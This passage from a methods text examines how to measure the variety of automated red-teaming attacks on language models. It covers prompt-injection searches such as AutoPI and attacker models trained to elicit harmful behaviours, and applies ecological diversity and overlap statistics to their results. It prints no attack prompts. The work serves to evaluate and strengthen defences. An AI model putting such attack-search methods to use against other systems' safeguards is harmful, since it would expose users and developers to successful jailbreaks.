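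Scores based on pairs do not depend on the number of successes, but they do not all rank the searches the same way. Damianakis and Psounis calculated the average difference between the technique labels of two successes, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no labels in common. The full search scored 0.75, PIMiner 0.60 and Climbing the Hill 0.33, partly because sets with fewer labels overlap less. With one embedding model, the mean distance between attacks was 0.47 for the full search and 0.45 for PIMiner, but with another, PIMiner's was higher. The claim that AutoPI reaches more techniques is therefore better supported than the claim that its attacks differ more from each other.

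The study's most eye-catching figure comes from far less data. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the full search covered "between 25% and 400%" more classes of technique than its rivals. It covered five classes, while the rivals covered four, two and one, and each search had only four to six successful attacks. The simple starting attack alone broke four scenarios. On the remaining scenarios, the full search had two successes and no other attacker had more than one. One more success for a rival could have changed the percentages substantially. Researchers should report such small samples as lists of what worked.

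### Does training narrow an attacker?

Tava avoided unequal samples by measuring the variety of all valid attacks, whether or not they succeeded. Before training and after every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours. The score was the average embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour, as a share of its value before training. Three separately trained attackers finished at 63%, 61% and 63%. The share of behaviours for which their first attack succeeded rose from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

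Including failed attacks gives this design a clear advantage, because the untrained attackers had too few successes for a useful comparison. But it also means the design measures something different from the others in this section. Before training, most of the measured variety came from failed attacks, and an attacker can lose that variety without losing any working technique.

The strategies of successful attacks changed in a less simple way. Pooling the three runs and converting the published shares to Hill numbers of order 1 gives 2.2 equally common families of strategy for the untrained attackers, 3.8 for the first three batches of training and 3.0 for the last three. The first figure comes from only 20 successes, but a sample of 20 would lower the second only to between 3.3 and 3.4 on average. Among successes, then, variety seems to have risen before it fell. (The untrained attackers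 faced different prompts, and pooling runs with different favourites can hide narrowing within each run.)

The individual runs also ended with different mixes of attack families. By the end of the first run, 79% of successes belonged to one family, and the effective number of families over the last four updates was about 2. In the third run, the effective number stayed between 3.5 and 4.4 throughout training. Yet the two attackers kept the same share of their embedding distance, so the distance score must have reflected something other than the balance between families, perhaps similar wording within each one.

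Attack length explains part of the narrowing. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before it. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the attackers had kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their initial distance. The 95% intervals all ended below 100%, so some narrowing remained, but above the 75% threshold he had set in advance for a clear reduction. The length groups were broad, so length may explain a little more.

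The decision to stop could also have exaggerated the result. The plan was to check the attackers every four rounds, and they did not meet the full test at the first two checks. When interim results were already below the threshold in all three runs, Tava decided to end training after the third check, partly for budget reasons. The scores fluctuated, and one attacker had earlier recovered from 66% to 83% within two updates. Stopping when scores are low tends to overstate a decline. The final check used new samples, but they came from the same attackers on the same behaviours, and 47% to 74% of the texts also appeared in the preceding samples.

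The downward trend is still convincing because it continued over many updates in all three runs. The size of the loss is less certain. Using a fixed stopping point and the 208 test behaviours that the study set aside but never used would give a better estimate.

### Which types two searches share

Two searches that find the same number of attack types may have found the same types or completely different ones. A team choosing a second search to run alongside its first will want to know how much the two overlap. The usual measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of types that both searches found divided by the number that at least one of them found.

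This index depends heavily on sample size. Take two samples of equal size from the uneven woodland in the first section, where one of the 20 species makes up 81% of the trees. Both samples come from the same source, so a good measure of overlap should be close to 1. Dividing the expected number of shared species by the expected total gives:

| Trees in each sample | Shared species | Species in either sample | Overlap |
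|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 19.7 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 0.99 |

The small samples seem to come from very different woodlands because each misses most of the rare species, and usually different ones. Samples of unequal size have the same problem. The overlap is again 0.22 when one sample has 20 trees and the other has 200.

Anne Chao and three co-authors published a corrected index in 2005. It replaces the number of shared types with two probabilities. U is the chance that a success from search A belongs to a type that B can also produce, and V is the same chance with the searches reversed. They combine into

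$$J=\frac{UV}{U+V-UV}$$

which is 1 if the searches can produce the same types and 0 if they have none in common. Rare types matter less here than in the ordinary index, because they contribute little to U or V.

The share of A's successes that belong to observed shared types is too low an estimate of U, since B may have missed some types that it can produce. The correction adds an estimate of the missing part. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the numbers of successes of type i in A and B, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sample sizes, then

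$$\hat U=\sum_{\text{shared}}\frac{x_i}{n_A}+\frac{n_B-1}{n_B}\cdot\frac{f_1}{2f_2}\sum_{\text{shared},\,y_i=1}\frac{x_i}{n_A}$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of shared types that B found exactly once and exactly twice. The factor $f_1/(2f_2)$ comes from Chao1, where it multiplies the number of types found once. Here it multiplies the fraction of A's successes that belong to the shared types B found once. Swapping A and B gives the estimate of V.

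Suppose that searches A and B have six types in common:

| Types | Successes in A | Successes in B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 110, 50, 20, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 4, 7, 2, 1, 5 |
| Found by A only | 8, 4, 1, 1 | – |
| Found by B only | – | 8, 2, 1 |

Searches A and B share 6 of the 13 attack types found, a Jaccard index of 0.46. The shared types account for 93% of A's successes and 72.5% of B's, which the correction raises to 93.5% and 78.7%. The corrected overlap is 0.75. The two searches therefore mostly produce the same kinds of attack, although more than half the types appeared in only one search.

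With samples this small, the correction is sensitive to single findings. Nearly all of the increase in V comes from one type that A found once and B found five times. The second search can still be useful when overlap is high, because a defender may care most about rare attacks that only one search found.

When only one search finds an attack type, that is stronger evidence of a difference if the other search had a real chance of finding it too. If search A has 200 successes and search B has 40, a type that accounts for 8 of A's successes would be absent from B's about 20% of the time even if it were equally common there, so its absence is weak evidence of a difference. But a type that accounts for 8 of B's successes would almost certainly appear among A's if it were anywhere near as common there. If it doesn't, B seems to reach something that A rarely does.

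The same reasoning applies to the AutoPI results, where Damianakis and Psounis found six techniques only among the full search's successes and three only among its rivals' successes. Among the rivals, Climbing the Hill alone had 788 labelled successes. If they were independent, a technique missing from all of them would probably account for less than 0.4% of its successes. The full search had only about 400 successes, so the limit for each of its three missing techniques is nearly twice as high. The full search also stopped at its first success in every scenario, so a technique late in its order may have had little chance to appear.
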